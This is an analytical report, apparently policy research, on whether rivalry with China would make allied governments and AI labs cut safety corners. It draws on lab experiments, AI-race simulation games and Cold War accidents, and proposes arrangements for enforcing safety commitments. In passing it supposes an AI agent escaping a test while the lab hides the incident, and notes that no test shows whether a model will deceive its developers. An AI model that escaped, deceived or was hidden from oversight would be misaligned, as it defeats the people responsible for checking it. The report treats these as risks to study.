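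A student who paid in therefore gave up 5 shekels and got 3 back, so he lost 2 whatever the others did. His two teammates got 3 each, so his team gained 4 in total, while the other team lost 9. All six players went home with 14 shekels if nobody paid in but only 9 if everyone did, so loyalty to the team left everybody poorer when both sides showed it, as in an arms race.

Bornstein and Ben-Yossef compared this game with an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, in which students had the same incentives within their team but no opponents. According to Weisel and Zultan's *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* (2021), the cooperation rate was 54.7% with an opposing team and 27.2% without one. The payoffs can't explain the gap, because in both games a selfish student would never have paid and one who cared only about his team would always have paid. Dengler and Mahl suggest that having opponents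 made the students identify with their team or want to beat the other team.

Several later studies found the same effect. Bornstein and Erev (1994), in *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance*, report that it also appeared in a real-life setting, where members were not all in the same position and could choose how much to contribute.

However, the extra cooperation may wear off. In *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, Bornstein, Winter and Goren had people play both games for 40 rounds. Players cooperated more against a rival at first, but contributions fell and the difference disappeared. In *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, Goren and Bornstein found that players who couldn't talk to their teammates gradually learned that contributing was not in their interest. Allied governments can talk to each other, but they also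 deal with each other for years and know well what they give up with each concession.

### A target can work as well as a rival

A rival also gives a group a score to beat, and that alone might make people contribute more. Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, tested this in four online studies with 2,828 people. They put participants in groups of ten and gave each 30 cents. They doubled all contributions and split the total equally within the group, so a person who gave 10 cents got 2 back while the other nine shared 18.

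Each group then faced one of four situations:

- Control: there was no prize.
- Competition: two groups competed, and each member of the one that contributed more won 10 cents.
- Social threshold: each member won 10 cents if the group beat what another group had contributed earlier. The other group lost nothing.
- Non-social threshold: each member won 10 cents if the group passed a randomly chosen benchmark, usually around two thirds of the maximum.

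The table shows the average share of their money that people contributed. In study 4, the winners received only the label "gold-star contributor".

| Study | Control | Competition | Social threshold | Non-social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 65% | 70% | Not tested |
| 2 | 54% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| 3 | 59% | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| 4 | 58% | 71% | 72% | 72% |

Competition raised contributions by 13 to 18 percentage points, but so did a target threshold with no rival. When Jordan and colleagues pooled the four studies, they found no significant difference between competition and the two thresholds. The pooled sample was large enough that they would probably have detected a true difference of more than about five points.

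The one distinct effect of competition was to make people care less about outsiders. Participants rated how happy they would be if a member of the other group won money and if that person lost money. The gap between the two ratings was 0.07 after a competition and 0.17 in the control condition, and both threshold conditions were close to the control. Regard for members of one's own group rose about equally with all three kinds of prize.

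If this carries over to AI, a bloc could get its members to cooperate without invoking China. For example, governments could promise all the labs time on a shared computing cluster once they had jointly finished 500 safety evaluations. Such a target would also avoid the extra ill will towards outsiders, which corresponds to enmity in race models.

The explanation doesn't fit every experiment equally well. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's game had no threshold, because each contributor changed the payouts by the same 3 shekels. The students may still have treated having more contributors as a win, and study 4 suggests that people will pay for a purely symbolic victory. The stakes in all four studies were also tiny, and group members had no history with each other or with the other side.

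### When only some members are threatened

A shared adversary rarely threatens all allies equally. Japan has more to fear from China than the Netherlands does, while the Netherlands loses more revenue from restrictions on selling chip-making equipment to China. In *The conflict-cooperation effect persists under intragroup payoff asymmetry* (2021), Theelen and Böhm found that when an outside group threatened only some members, both the threatened and the safe members cooperated more. Feeling closer to the group accounted for part of the increase, especially among people who were otherwise selfish.

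This is encouraging for a bloc in which some members are more threatened than others. But ASML does profitable business in China, and the safe members in the experiment had no such ties to the outside group, so the result probably overstates how willing a less threatened ally would be to cooperate.

Weisel and Zultan argue that the effect also depends on whom people think the threat is aimed at. An outside threat can raise cooperation when people see their group as the target, but lower it when they see themselves as the target, because they then help themselves instead of the group.

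Their main evidence comes from changing the instructions to Bornstein's game without changing the payoffs. Under the usual instructions, which compare the two teams' total contributions, a rival team raised contributions only slightly overall, but from 33% to 55% among players who tended to care about others. The alternative instructions told players how much each contribution by a teammate or an opponent would add to or take from their own earnings. Under these instructions, a rival team lowered contributions from 61% to 31%.

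The change of wording produced a large reversal, but it may have affected more than how players saw the threat. The two sets of instructions also produced very different results when there was no rival team (33% and 61%). In a later experiment, all the players faced a rival and divided ten tokens between themselves and the conflict. They gave 48% to the conflict when the instructions described a threat to the group and 38% when they described a threat to the individual.

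Half of the teams in the later experiment could chat before deciding. Teams that talked about helping each other contributed more, but talk of beating or harming the opponents was not clearly linked to contributions. This suggests that loyalty to teammates mattered more than hostility to outsiders.

Weisel and Zultan also cite evidence from outside the laboratory. The attacks of 11 September 2001 increased Americans' support for President Bush, but people with personal ties to the victims supported him less. People who had met the victims of a cyclone became more generous in an experiment, while those who had lost property became less so. Weisel and Zultan acknowledge that these are only correlations. People who have just lost their property also have less to give.

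Chinese competition could be either kind of threat, so it could unite the bloc's governments while dividing their labs. If Chinese spies stole an American model's weights, every government in the bloc might feel exposed, and labs might be more willing to share security advice. If a cheap Chinese model took half of Mistral's customers, Mistral would have to save itself, perhaps by releasing its next model early.

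### Leaders who exaggerate the threat

Someone who gains from the group's cooperation has a reason to make the threat look worse than it is. Weisel and Zultan cite a University of Guelph experiment for its main result, but it also tested whether people exaggerate threats in this way. Its 120 participants played 20 rounds in groups of three. In each round, one member received 80 lab dollars and the other two received 50 each. Every dollar put into a common fund returned 50 cents to each of the three members.

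Each round also carried a random risk that the group would fail, in which case everyone would lose their earnings from that round and the previous one. Each dollar in the fund reduced this risk by half a percentage point. Half of the groups read that failure meant losing out to rival firms, and the other half read that it meant running short of money to operate. The two versions had identical incentives, and fewer than 6% of the words differed.

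People who read about rivals contributed about 7 percentage points more of their money. The difference seemed to shrink as the risk rose, perhaps because people who are almost certain to lose everything care little about the cause. This may explain why Jordan and colleagues found no special effect of rivals, since their groups faced an all-or-nothing target.

Members could also pay to change the risk announced to the group, without changing the real risk. Each dollar moved the announced figure by 5 points. Members of both ranks usually paid to raise it. When the threat was a rival, the top-ranked member spent a larger share of her money on exaggeration than the others did. The gap was 0.64 percentage points, or about 50 cents out of 80 dollars. There was no clear difference when the threat was a shortage of money.

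Exaggerating the announced risk benefited the top-ranked member by increasing the fund and leaving the other two with less money to challenge her. She could lose her position if she kept less than the two of them combined. On average, high-ranking members spent $1.50 a round on changing the announced risk, which drew roughly $1.80 in extra contributions from the other two.

The leading country or lab in a bloc has a similar incentive. Allies who believe China is about to catch up may put their engineers into an American-led project instead of building a competitor. An effect of 50 cents is no evidence that any official has misled an ally. Qian attributes Washington's inflated view of Chinese AI to honest mistakes, but the people best placed to correct them may have little reason to do so.

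### Allies who must divide the prize

Cooperation against a rival doesn't necessarily outlast the rival. In *Brothers in arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) had alliances fight an enemy for a prize. Some winning allies then had to fight each other over it. According to Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over*, each alliance had two players, and the researchers compared allies who expected this second fight with allies who knew from the start how they would share the prize.

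Once the alliance had won, solidarity disappeared and the former allies fought each other even harder than strangers did. They also expected this fight and put less effort into beating the enemy than allies who would share the prize equally and peacefully.

The finding about lower effort is the less certain of the two. An earlier version of the study, *Brothers in Arms* (2010), found that the prospect of a later fight did not discourage the allies, and that they relied on each other to do the work much less than economic theory predicts.

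Member governments may face a fight of this kind over a joint project's finished model. If Britain and France both expect to fight over who can sell it, each might keep its best researchers at home. They could avoid this by agreeing on their shares at the start. But Ke and colleagues measured effort to beat the enemy, so such an agreement might speed up the race with China, as Münster's model of rivalry within groups also implies, without improving testing.

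### The "Intelligence Rising" games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A game usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams. One team represented the United States, one represented China, and the other two represented technology companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Tencent or Baidu.

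In each turn, which represented about two years, a team chose two policy actions and decided how to divide its AI research effort. It could keep either decision secret. A facilitator judged what happened next, often with dice. In 39 of the 43 games, at least some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

In most games, the two states competed through companies by giving them money, buying their services or setting up public-private partnerships with them. In a large minority of games, the states competed directly, usually by trying to nationalise a company. Chinese companies tended to act in unison with their government, but American companies wanted something in return for cooperating. In quite a few games, American companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for resources or favourable policies, although they sometimes refused.

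American companies also worked behind their government's back much more often than Chinese ones. For example, a company might sign a treaty banning more powerful AI until all the safety research was complete, then keep developing it in secret. Agreements between the states to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare. When teams reached one, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research resources chose to cheat.

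The company teams spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety was important, but often neglected it themselves. Many ignored it until they were close to the final system, then rushed to fill the gaps or tried to get governments and competitors to share the cost. No team delayed releasing the final system because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some players paused at an earlier stage, and those games tended to end better.

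Several teams often finished in the same turn, and each then rolled separately to find out whether its system was safe. One unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, for example, two systems would both be safe 64% of the time, and three would all be safe only 51% of the time.

These games give some support to the worry that a shared adversary can unite a bloc without making it careful. American companies joined partnerships with their government and sometimes collaborated with each other on safety midway through the game, but still acted recklessly at the end. The games can't show that China's presence caused this, because there were no games without China for comparison.

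Another reason for caution is that Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped write the paper and had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is not surprising that companies did. Players who know that the game is about to end also don't have to live with the consequences of an accident. Outside the game, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work in 2026, though neither was about to release a system as powerful as the final one in the game.

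The games also contained only one Western government, so they don't show how allies such as Britain and France would compete over their shares of a project. The designers tried adding other teams in early versions, but those that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly regulate its developers had few useful actions and rarely changed the outcome. Most members of a real bloc are in roughly that position, although a few control something the leading labs need, as the Netherlands does with chip-making machines.

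### Cooperating to win and cooperating on safety

In the experiments, a cooperative person gives up money to help the group win a prize or avoid a loss. An AI lab that runs a long safety test also gives something up for others, but the test may make its bloc less likely to win. Such a lab would be cooperating on safety but not in the race. Bornstein's game cannot be used to separate these two kinds of cooperation because its players have only one way to help.

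Suppose players could divide ten tokens between their own account, their group's speed and its safety. A rival might change their choices in either of two ways:

| Situation | Own account | Speed | Safety | Total given to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rival makes members more loyal | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Rival makes members hurry | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

These numbers are invented. In both cases, a researcher who recorded only the total would report that the rival had raised cooperation from 60% to 80%, even though the members spent more on safety in one case and cut safety spending by two thirds in the other.

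In the 2026 AI race experiment, playing safely slowed players down, and falling behind led people to play unsafely. But the players competed as individuals, so the experiment can't show how allies treat one another when they face a common rival.

An experiment that combined the two approaches could use groups of three and the ten tokens above. Tokens spent on speed would help the group win a shared prize, and tokens spent on safety would reduce the risk of an accident that cost every group its earnings. In three separate conditions, a group would receive the prize regardless of its speed, only if it reached a fixed speed, or only if it beat another group. The researchers would set the fixed speed at about what a typical rival achieves, so that the prize was equally hard to win in the last two conditions. This design, which follows Jordan and colleagues, would separate the effect of a rival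 from the effect of a target.

For half of the groups in each situation, safety tokens would also slow the group down. If a rival made people spend more on safety when it didn't slow their group but less when it did, loyalty to the group would not be enough to protect safety. If spending on safety rose either way, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that a shared adversary encourages restraint.

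The experiment would be affordable. In Jordan and colleagues' studies, individual contributions had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. If spending on safety varied as much, the researchers would need about 250 people in each of the six conditions, or 1,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change. Online volunteers playing for small sums would still be a poor guide to how ministers behave, so the experiment would be worth repeating with officials and lab employees.

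The researchers could also privately warn one member of each group that the project had a serious fault, and let the group chat before choosing. They could then count how often that member passed the warning on and how often the others agreed to spend more on safety. If groups that faced a rival dismissed more of these warnings, a minister who asked her allies for three more months of testing could expect them to dismiss her request too.

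## What happened in earlier alliances and arms programmes?

Cold War arms programmes show what governments, engineers and companies did when lives and careers were at stake, whereas participants in experiments and simulations risk little. Only two of the four cases below involve competition within an alliance. In the other two, the R-16 and submarine cases, the competitors belonged to one state.

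| Case | Who competed, and for what | Precaution cut | Who could have stopped it | The adversary's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, 1957 | Britain, for a hydrogen bomb and American nuclear secrets | Safety margins in a reactor, then openness about the fire | The Atomic Energy Authority and ministers | Made the bomb urgent |
| R-16 missile, 1960 | Soviet design bureaus, for missile programmes | Draining and clearing a faulty rocket | The marshal in charge, or the Kremlin | Made the missile urgent |
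| Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1980s | Western firms, for export sales | Export controls | The Japanese and Norwegian governments | Bought the machines |
| US submarines, from 1963 | Shipyards, for Navy work | Inspection of pipe joints, before the reform | The Navy | Made the Navy want more submarines at sea |

### Windscale: pressure for a bomb and an alliance

Britain had worked with the United States on the first atomic bomb, but a 1946 American law ended the collaboration. The British government therefore decided to make its own plutonium, as the American Nuclear Society's *The story of the Windscale Piles* explains. Two reactors, called piles, started up at Windscale, on England's north-west coast, in 1950 and 1951. Each was a block of graphite with horizontal channels that held uranium fuel in aluminium cartridges. Air blowing through the channels carried heat away from the cartridges' fins.

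The aluminium in Windscale's cartridges was absorbing too many neutrons. To get more out of the piles, staff clipped about a million of the cartridges' fins by hand in August and September 1950, according to the historian Lorna Arnold, quoted in Lowry (2017).

Larger changes followed after the cabinet approved a hydrogen bomb in July 1954. The programme needed tritium, a form of hydrogen that reactors make by bombarding lithium with neutrons. Britain had no time to build another reactor, partly because talks on a test ban might soon stop it from testing. Staff at Windscale instead loaded Pile 1 with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily. Engineers later made room for more material in each cartridge and cut back the fins again, so the pile ran hotter. Technical staff warned about the danger, but their superiors went ahead. The new loading also created hot spots away from the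 pile's thermometers, which were still where the original design had put them.

Techniques de l'Ingénieur describes the Windscale piles as the bottleneck of the British defence programme and argues that an accident was bound to happen.

The Windscale fire began during maintenance. Graphite stores energy when neutrons hit it, and the operators periodically heated the pile to release this energy. On 8 October 1957 they heated it a second time while parts of it were still getting hotter. Two days later they found burning fuel. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, estimated that about 120 channels were on fire. He eventually put the fire out with water, though he feared this might cause an explosion. The authorities banned the sale of milk from a 500-square-kilometre area because of radioactive iodine. Later calculations estimated about 100 fatal cancers, although recent studies have not found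 an increase.

The damage would probably have been worse without filters on the chimneys. Terence Price, a young physicist, had worked out what a fire might release, but the chairman of the design committee told him that nobody could filter two tons of air a second. John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research, insisted on filters anyway. According to Nuclear Engineering International, colleagues called them "Cockcroft's follies".

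It is less clear that the rush for tritium started the fire. The official inquiry, under Sir William Penney, blamed the second heating and thought a uranium cartridge had most likely failed first, though it could not rule out a lithium-magnesium one. Arnold, who studied the papers three decades later, concluded that the exact cause was still unknown and that the government had been unfair to the operators. They had few instruments for the job, and their written guidance was a memo of under a hundred words. Whichever cartridge failed, the pressure for bomb material helps explain why they were running such a difficult procedure with so little help.

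Nobody independent of the programme could have stopped it. Even the inquiry into the Windscale fire was largely internal. Penney led Britain's bomb development and was the customer for Windscale's plutonium, and its other members worked for the Atomic Energy Authority or advised it, according to the prime minister's answer in Hansard (1957).

The alliance with the United States mattered most after the fire. The National Security Archive records that on 24 October the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was in Washington discussing exchanges of nuclear weapons information with President Eisenhower. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, three weeks earlier. Two days after the Washington talks, Penney finished his report, which strongly criticised the organisation of the site. The Atomic Energy Authority wanted to publish it in full, but Macmillan refused. In *Journal marks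 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017), Richard Wakeford, the editor of a radiation protection journal, says Macmillan feared that the failings described in the report could jeopardise nuclear cooperation. Macmillan also worried about public confidence in Britain's own nuclear programme.

On 8 November, according to Hansard, Macmillan told Parliament that he was anxious to give the fullest possible information, and he presented a less technical version of the accident report. Nuclear Engineering International considers that version's account of the accident accurate but calls it "expurgated". Macmillan kept the original report even from Christopher Hinton, who was by then running the electricity industry and would depend on the next generation of reactors.

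The United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. Baylis, a historian of the agreement, has called it one of the most remarkable ever made between two sovereign states. Earlier attempts at nuclear cooperation had produced distrust and no lasting results, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

It is hard to say whether keeping the report secret helped. Eisenhower already thought the 1946 law a mistake, and Sputnik gave him another reason to share secrets. Britain also carried out its first successful hydrogen bomb test on the day Macmillan spoke to Parliament. But Macmillan kept the report secret because he believed that candour might lose Britain its place in the partnership.

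A member government that wanted access to American AI models could be similarly tempted to hide an accident at one of its labs, and might find it easier to do so. Macmillan had to admit to the fire because there was radioactive iodine in the milk, whereas an AI agent that escaped from a test and caused no visible damage might leave evidence only on the lab's own servers.

Britain created a Nuclear Installations Inspectorate after the fire. Ronald Gausden, who was in charge of the piles when the fire broke out, joined the inspectorate in 1960 and later led it. The inspectorate at first had no power over the Atomic Energy Authority, so the organisation that had the accident continued to supervise itself.

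### The R-16: a rival or a deadline?

On 24 October 1960 a Soviet ballistic missile, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad in Kazakhstan while about 250 people were working around it. The official list plus two soldiers whose bodies were found later makes 92 dead, though other counts differ.

Mikhail Yangel's design bureau developed the missile. His former superior, Sergei Korolev, had built the first Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-7, which needed extremely cold liquid oxygen and was slow to prepare. Yangel's missile used propellants that were easier to store, so it could launch much faster, as Aerospaceweb's *Nedelin Disaster* explains. If it worked, it would replace the R-7 as the main Soviet weapon.

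RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs the accident from documents and witness accounts. Yangel and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, wanted a successful launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Yangel sent the missile to the launch site in September with many technical problems unsolved.

Crews fuelled the rocket on 23 October. They soon found a leak of more than 140 drops a minute, which managers accepted. Then a faulty control panel burst the seals that kept fuel out of the first-stage engines. A rocket in that state could stay fuelled for only two days. The launch site had no procedure for draining it, and draining would have made it unusable. The site's commander, Konstantin Gerchik, later said that his team had still proposed draining the rocket and taking it off the pad, but that their superiors refused. By some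 accounts, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance for such things in a nuclear war.

The crew repaired the rocket where it stood and ran several tests at once to save time. Someone had left a switch that controlled the firing sequence in the wrong position. By the time the crew noticed, the batteries were live and the seals on the second stage were open. Moving the switch back to zero lit the second-stage engine, and its flame burned through the fuel tank below.

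Safety rules required anyone not essential to leave before fuelling. Gerchik could not enforce this against Nedelin, who was his boss and chaired the commission overseeing the tests. On the second day Nedelin sat in a chair less than 20 metres from the rocket. Witnesses recalled the Kremlin calling at least twice to ask when it would fly.

Rivalry between Yangel and Korolev helps to explain why the missile was there so early. Soviet designers could be bitter competitors, and participants later blamed the failure of the Soviet Moon rocket on a clash between Korolev and the engine designer Valentin Glushko (Siddiqi 2014, *Fighting Each Other*). *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a post on a rocketry forum, claims that Yangel's side wanted to outdo Korolev's next missile, the R-9, and that infighting kept Yangel from hiring the best designer for the electrical system. The post is weak evidence, but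 the second claim would matter if true, because investigators put much of the blame for the catastrophe on the control system.

The political deadline and Nedelin's authority over the safety staff explain far more of what happened that day, including the decision to keep working on a fuelled rocket, than rivalry with Korolev does. Korolev had no part in the decisions on the pad, and without him Nedelin would still have had the anniversary, the calls from Moscow and a missile he had to launch within two days or lose. Rivalry may have made an accident more likely by bringing the tests forward.

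Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette. Two colleagues went with him, apparently hoping to talk him into another delay.

The investigators found that managers had been overconfident, and they recommended changes to the control system and the order of work. They also wanted to resume testing the next month, but RussianSpaceWeb reports that the next missile reached the site in January 1961, under a new chairman who made people personally responsible for technical work. The state did slow down, but only after it had lost the head of its missile forces.

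The Soviet government punished nobody for the 1960 Nedelin disaster and kept it secret, telling families to keep quiet, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*. Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash. The official Soviet media published their first account of the disaster in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*.

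An AI lab can pause more easily than Nedelin could, because engineers can usually stop a training run, save the model and continue later. But everyone at the launch site knew that rocket fuel could kill them, while AI developers often disagree about whether their systems are dangerous at all.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and CoCom

In the 1980s, companies in two allied countries broke a rule that existed to protect the alliance. The rule came from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which Western governments had set up in Paris at the start of the Cold War. By the mid-1980s, its members were Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland.

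CoCom kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian products with military uses. A company that wanted to sell a listed product to a communist country applied to its own government. If the government wanted to allow a sale that CoCom normally banned, it had to ask the other members, and any of them could veto the sale.

The veto in CoCom only worked if applicants described their exports honestly. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and it had no inspectors and no power to punish anyone. Each government wrote its own export laws, checked its own companies and decided how much to spend on those checks. A company could therefore avoid the other members' scrutiny altogether by describing a banned machine as a permitted one.

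In October 1980 Soviet intelligence officers told a Japanese trading firm in Moscow that they wanted a machine to make propellers for large vessels. The firm put them in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine agreed to sell them four huge milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes. Smoother and more accurate propellers make a submarine quieter. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian arms company, supplied the computers that controlled the machines.

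Both companies gave their governments false descriptions of what they were selling, and the machines reached a shipyard in Leningrad in 1982 and 1983. CoCom learned of the deal in December 1985 from a letter by Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for the trading firm. It passed the complaint to Tokyo, where officials asked Toshiba Machine about it, accepted its denial and did not pursue the matter until the United States produced more evidence.

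Japan had little reason to check exports more closely. Its trade ministry both promoted and restricted exports, and reportedly had only a few dozen people to handle around 200,000 licence applications a year. Norway's government was supposed to police Kongsberg, a company it owned. Stricter enforcement would have cost either country sales, while most of the benefit would have gone to the alliance as a whole, as Olson and Zeckhauser's account of free-riding predicts.

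The penalties under Japanese law were also tiny. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen in 1988, or about $16,000. The machines had sold for roughly $17 million, about a thousand times the fine, so the company could have paid it out of the profit even if it had been certain of getting caught. Two executives received suspended prison sentences. The time limit for charging them over the original machines had passed, so prosecutors relied on later shipments.

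The American reaction did much more damage. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred the government from buying most of the parent companies' products.

How much the machines helped the Soviet Navy is disputed. American officials blamed them for quieter submarines, but Soviet designers had made progress on quieting before the machines arrived. John Walker, an American spy, had also been selling Moscow information that showed how easily the US Navy could track Soviet submarines.

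The affair shows that an alliance can get little loyalty from its own companies. Race models treat the adversary as a competitor the allies would hate to lose to, but Toshiba Machine treated the Soviet Union as a customer with $17 million to spend. Competition from other suppliers may have made the sale more tempting. Norwegian police concluded in 1987 that companies elsewhere in Western Europe had also sold the Soviet Union machine tools with Kongsberg controls, so a firm that obeyed the rules could reasonably suspect that a competitor would break them. But nobody has shown that this was why Toshiba Machine lied.

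Enforcement improved once the United States had penalised carelessness. Japan lengthened its maximum prison sentence and the time limit for prosecutions, and hired more licensing staff. In January 1988 CoCom's members agreed to shorten the lists of controlled exports and enforce the remaining controls more strictly. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Cold War. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each government decide on its own exports, and no member can veto another's sale.

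CoCom's closest equivalent today is the promise in the San Francisco Declaration to keep sensitive technology from outsiders. CoCom is a poorer guide to testing, because its purpose was to keep good machines from an enemy and it did not try to find out whether they were safe. Enforcement may also be harder with AI, because someone could copy a model's weights over the internet, whereas a customs officer who suspected Toshiba Machine could have opened the crate.

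### Thresher and the submarine safety programme

The US Navy's experience after 1963 is more encouraging. On 10 April that year, the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England with 129 people aboard, just after a long period of work at the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard.

The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe carrying seawater had probably failed in the engine room. The water would then have damaged electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air system. Some specialists dispute this sequence and argue an electrical failure came first.

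The court also found poor workmanship and poor record-keeping. *Thresher* had about 3,000 pipe joints of one type that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that the yard had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14% of the tested joints were substandard. If the rest were no better, *Thresher* went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

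Officials limited this precaution to save time. There is no good evidence that competition between shipyards was the reason. Portsmouth belonged to the Navy, which set the schedule and would have had to accept the delay.

The Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme in December 1963. It covers the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and those that let the crew recover from flooding. The yard must be able to show what each part is made of, who installed it and how it performed in tests. The Navy calls this "objective quality evidence" and requires records such as a signed pressure test, rather than an engineer's assurance that a weld looks sound.

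Navy auditors check the shipyards regularly and inspect each submarine before certifying it. A submarine cannot make unrestricted dives until it is certified. The rules continue to apply in service, so a crew that opens a certified pipe to replace a valve must record the work and test the pipe again.

The Navy also divides authority over a submarine. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, technical specialists decide which designs and repairs are acceptable, and a separate safety office checks that everyone has complied. A manager who is running late can choose between options the specialists have approved, but cannot choose a cheaper one they have not approved. Nedelin in practice had all three roles at the R-16 launch pad.

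Shipyards, among them Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia, competed for submarine orders during much of the Cold War. The Navy's SUBSAFE rules applied equally to them all. A yard could still win by being more efficient, but it could not openly offer a lower price by skipping the pressure tests. The Navy had good reasons to enforce the rules because it bought from every yard and would lose the crew and the ship in an accident. It enforced them even while building missile submarines at great speed to deter the Soviet Union.

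### How good is the record?

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea since the programme began.

That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early losses involved much more primitive vessels. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of *Thresher*, the Navy lost two other submarines, one after a battery explosion and the other in a collision. *Thresher* is the only loss from those 18 years that SUBSAFE was clearly designed to prevent. That rate would mean three or four more such losses in the 63 years since, and the chance of having none by luck would be about 3%. The programme has probably saved lives, but these figures alone do not prove it, because a rate based on one accident is very uncertain and submarines have also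 improved in other ways.

The Navy has lost one submarine since 1963, *Scorpion*, which sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy counts it separately because it never had a SUBSAFE certificate and because the evidence suggests that something outside SUBSAFE's scope caused the loss. The court of inquiry could not settle on a cause. Proposed explanations include a torpedo accident and a battery explosion.

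Counting only certified submarines is a fair way to judge whether SUBSAFE's technical checks work, but a less fair test of whether a safety programme can hold up against pressure from an adversary. *Scorpion* had no certificate because the Navy had shortened its overhaul and postponed much of the safety work. The new requirements had created long queues at the shipyards, and commanders wanted attack submarines back at sea to follow Soviet ones. *Scorpion* went out with a limit on how deep it could dive and without a working version of the new emergency surfacing system. Even if none of this caused the sinking, the Navy had made an exception to its own safety rule when the rule kept submarines in the shipyard longer than commanders wanted.

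Suppliers can also cheat. In 2021 Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state, pleaded guilty to fraud after spending decades falsifying strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. Auditors from SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, had relied on the test records, which looked normal. The Navy had to work out which parts were affected, though prosecutors did not claim that any hull had failed.

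An AI version would face a larger problem, because nobody can test whether a model will deceive its developer in the way engineers can test a pipe beyond the pressure it has to withstand. A rule that demanded documentary evidence could still be useful, for example by making a lab prove that it had completed its promised six weeks of testing, but that would be much weaker evidence that the model was safe. A lab also has many more customers than a submarine yard, so one government's refusal to certify its model might not stop a release elsewhere. The Navy never had to get an ally's agreement, so its experience doesn't show whether several governments could share a certifier.

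### What can four cases prove?

Three of these cases are well known because something went badly wrong, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how often rivalry causes accidents. Suppose that 80 of 100 arms programmes had internal rivals, and that a tenth of the programmes with rivals and a tenth of those without had a serious accident. Eight of the ten accidents would then happen in programmes with rivals, and a historian who looked only at the accidents could easily blame rivalry even though it had caused none of them.

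In the 1950s the US Army and Air Force developed competing medium-range missiles, Jupiter and Thor, and neither programme had a launch-pad accident on the scale of the R-16 disaster. This suggests that rivalry alone was not enough to cause such an accident, though it does not show that rivalry was harmless.

Single cases are more useful for ruling out sweeping claims. The Toshiba Machine case shows that allied companies sometimes break the rules even when they share an adversary. SUBSAFE shows that strict safety checks are possible during an arms race, but there one Navy was policing its own suppliers, which does not show that allied governments would police each other.

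A better study would start with a list of programmes instead of a list of disasters, and compare accidents and near misses in programmes with and without close rivals. Secrecy would make this difficult. The Soviet press took 29 years to report the R-16 explosion, and the Penney report stayed classified for about as long. Researchers also cannot yet include any comparable AI accident that a government or lab has hidden.

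## Which arrangements could hold allied rivals to their safety commitments?

The US Navy could hold competing shipyards to its SUBSAFE rules because it bought from all of them and could refuse to certify a submarine. Nobody has that power over the labs and governments of an allied bloc. Some proposals would create it, while others would make corner-cutting less rewarding, so the bloc would need less policing. No bloc appears to have used any of them to enforce AI safety commitments, so the evidence comes mostly from models, legal analysis and comparisons with other industries.

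### One merged project

If the allies merged their frontier labs into one joint project, no allied lab could gain by releasing first. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, fewer teams usually mean a safer winner, which supports merging.

Forethought agrees that a merger would reduce racing between Western labs, but perhaps not by much. Governments could also reduce racing by regulating separate labs. And separate labs have some reasons to compete on safety, for example by looking for faults in each other's systems or publishing safety research to seem more responsible, which a merger would remove.

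Teams inside the project might still race each other. Suppose a British team and an American team each develop a design, and the project has enough chips to train only one design at full scale. If managers compare the designs after eight weeks, a team that spends three weeks on safety tests has five left to improve its design. But the managers can see both teams' work and order both to run the same tests, which is much harder with separate companies.

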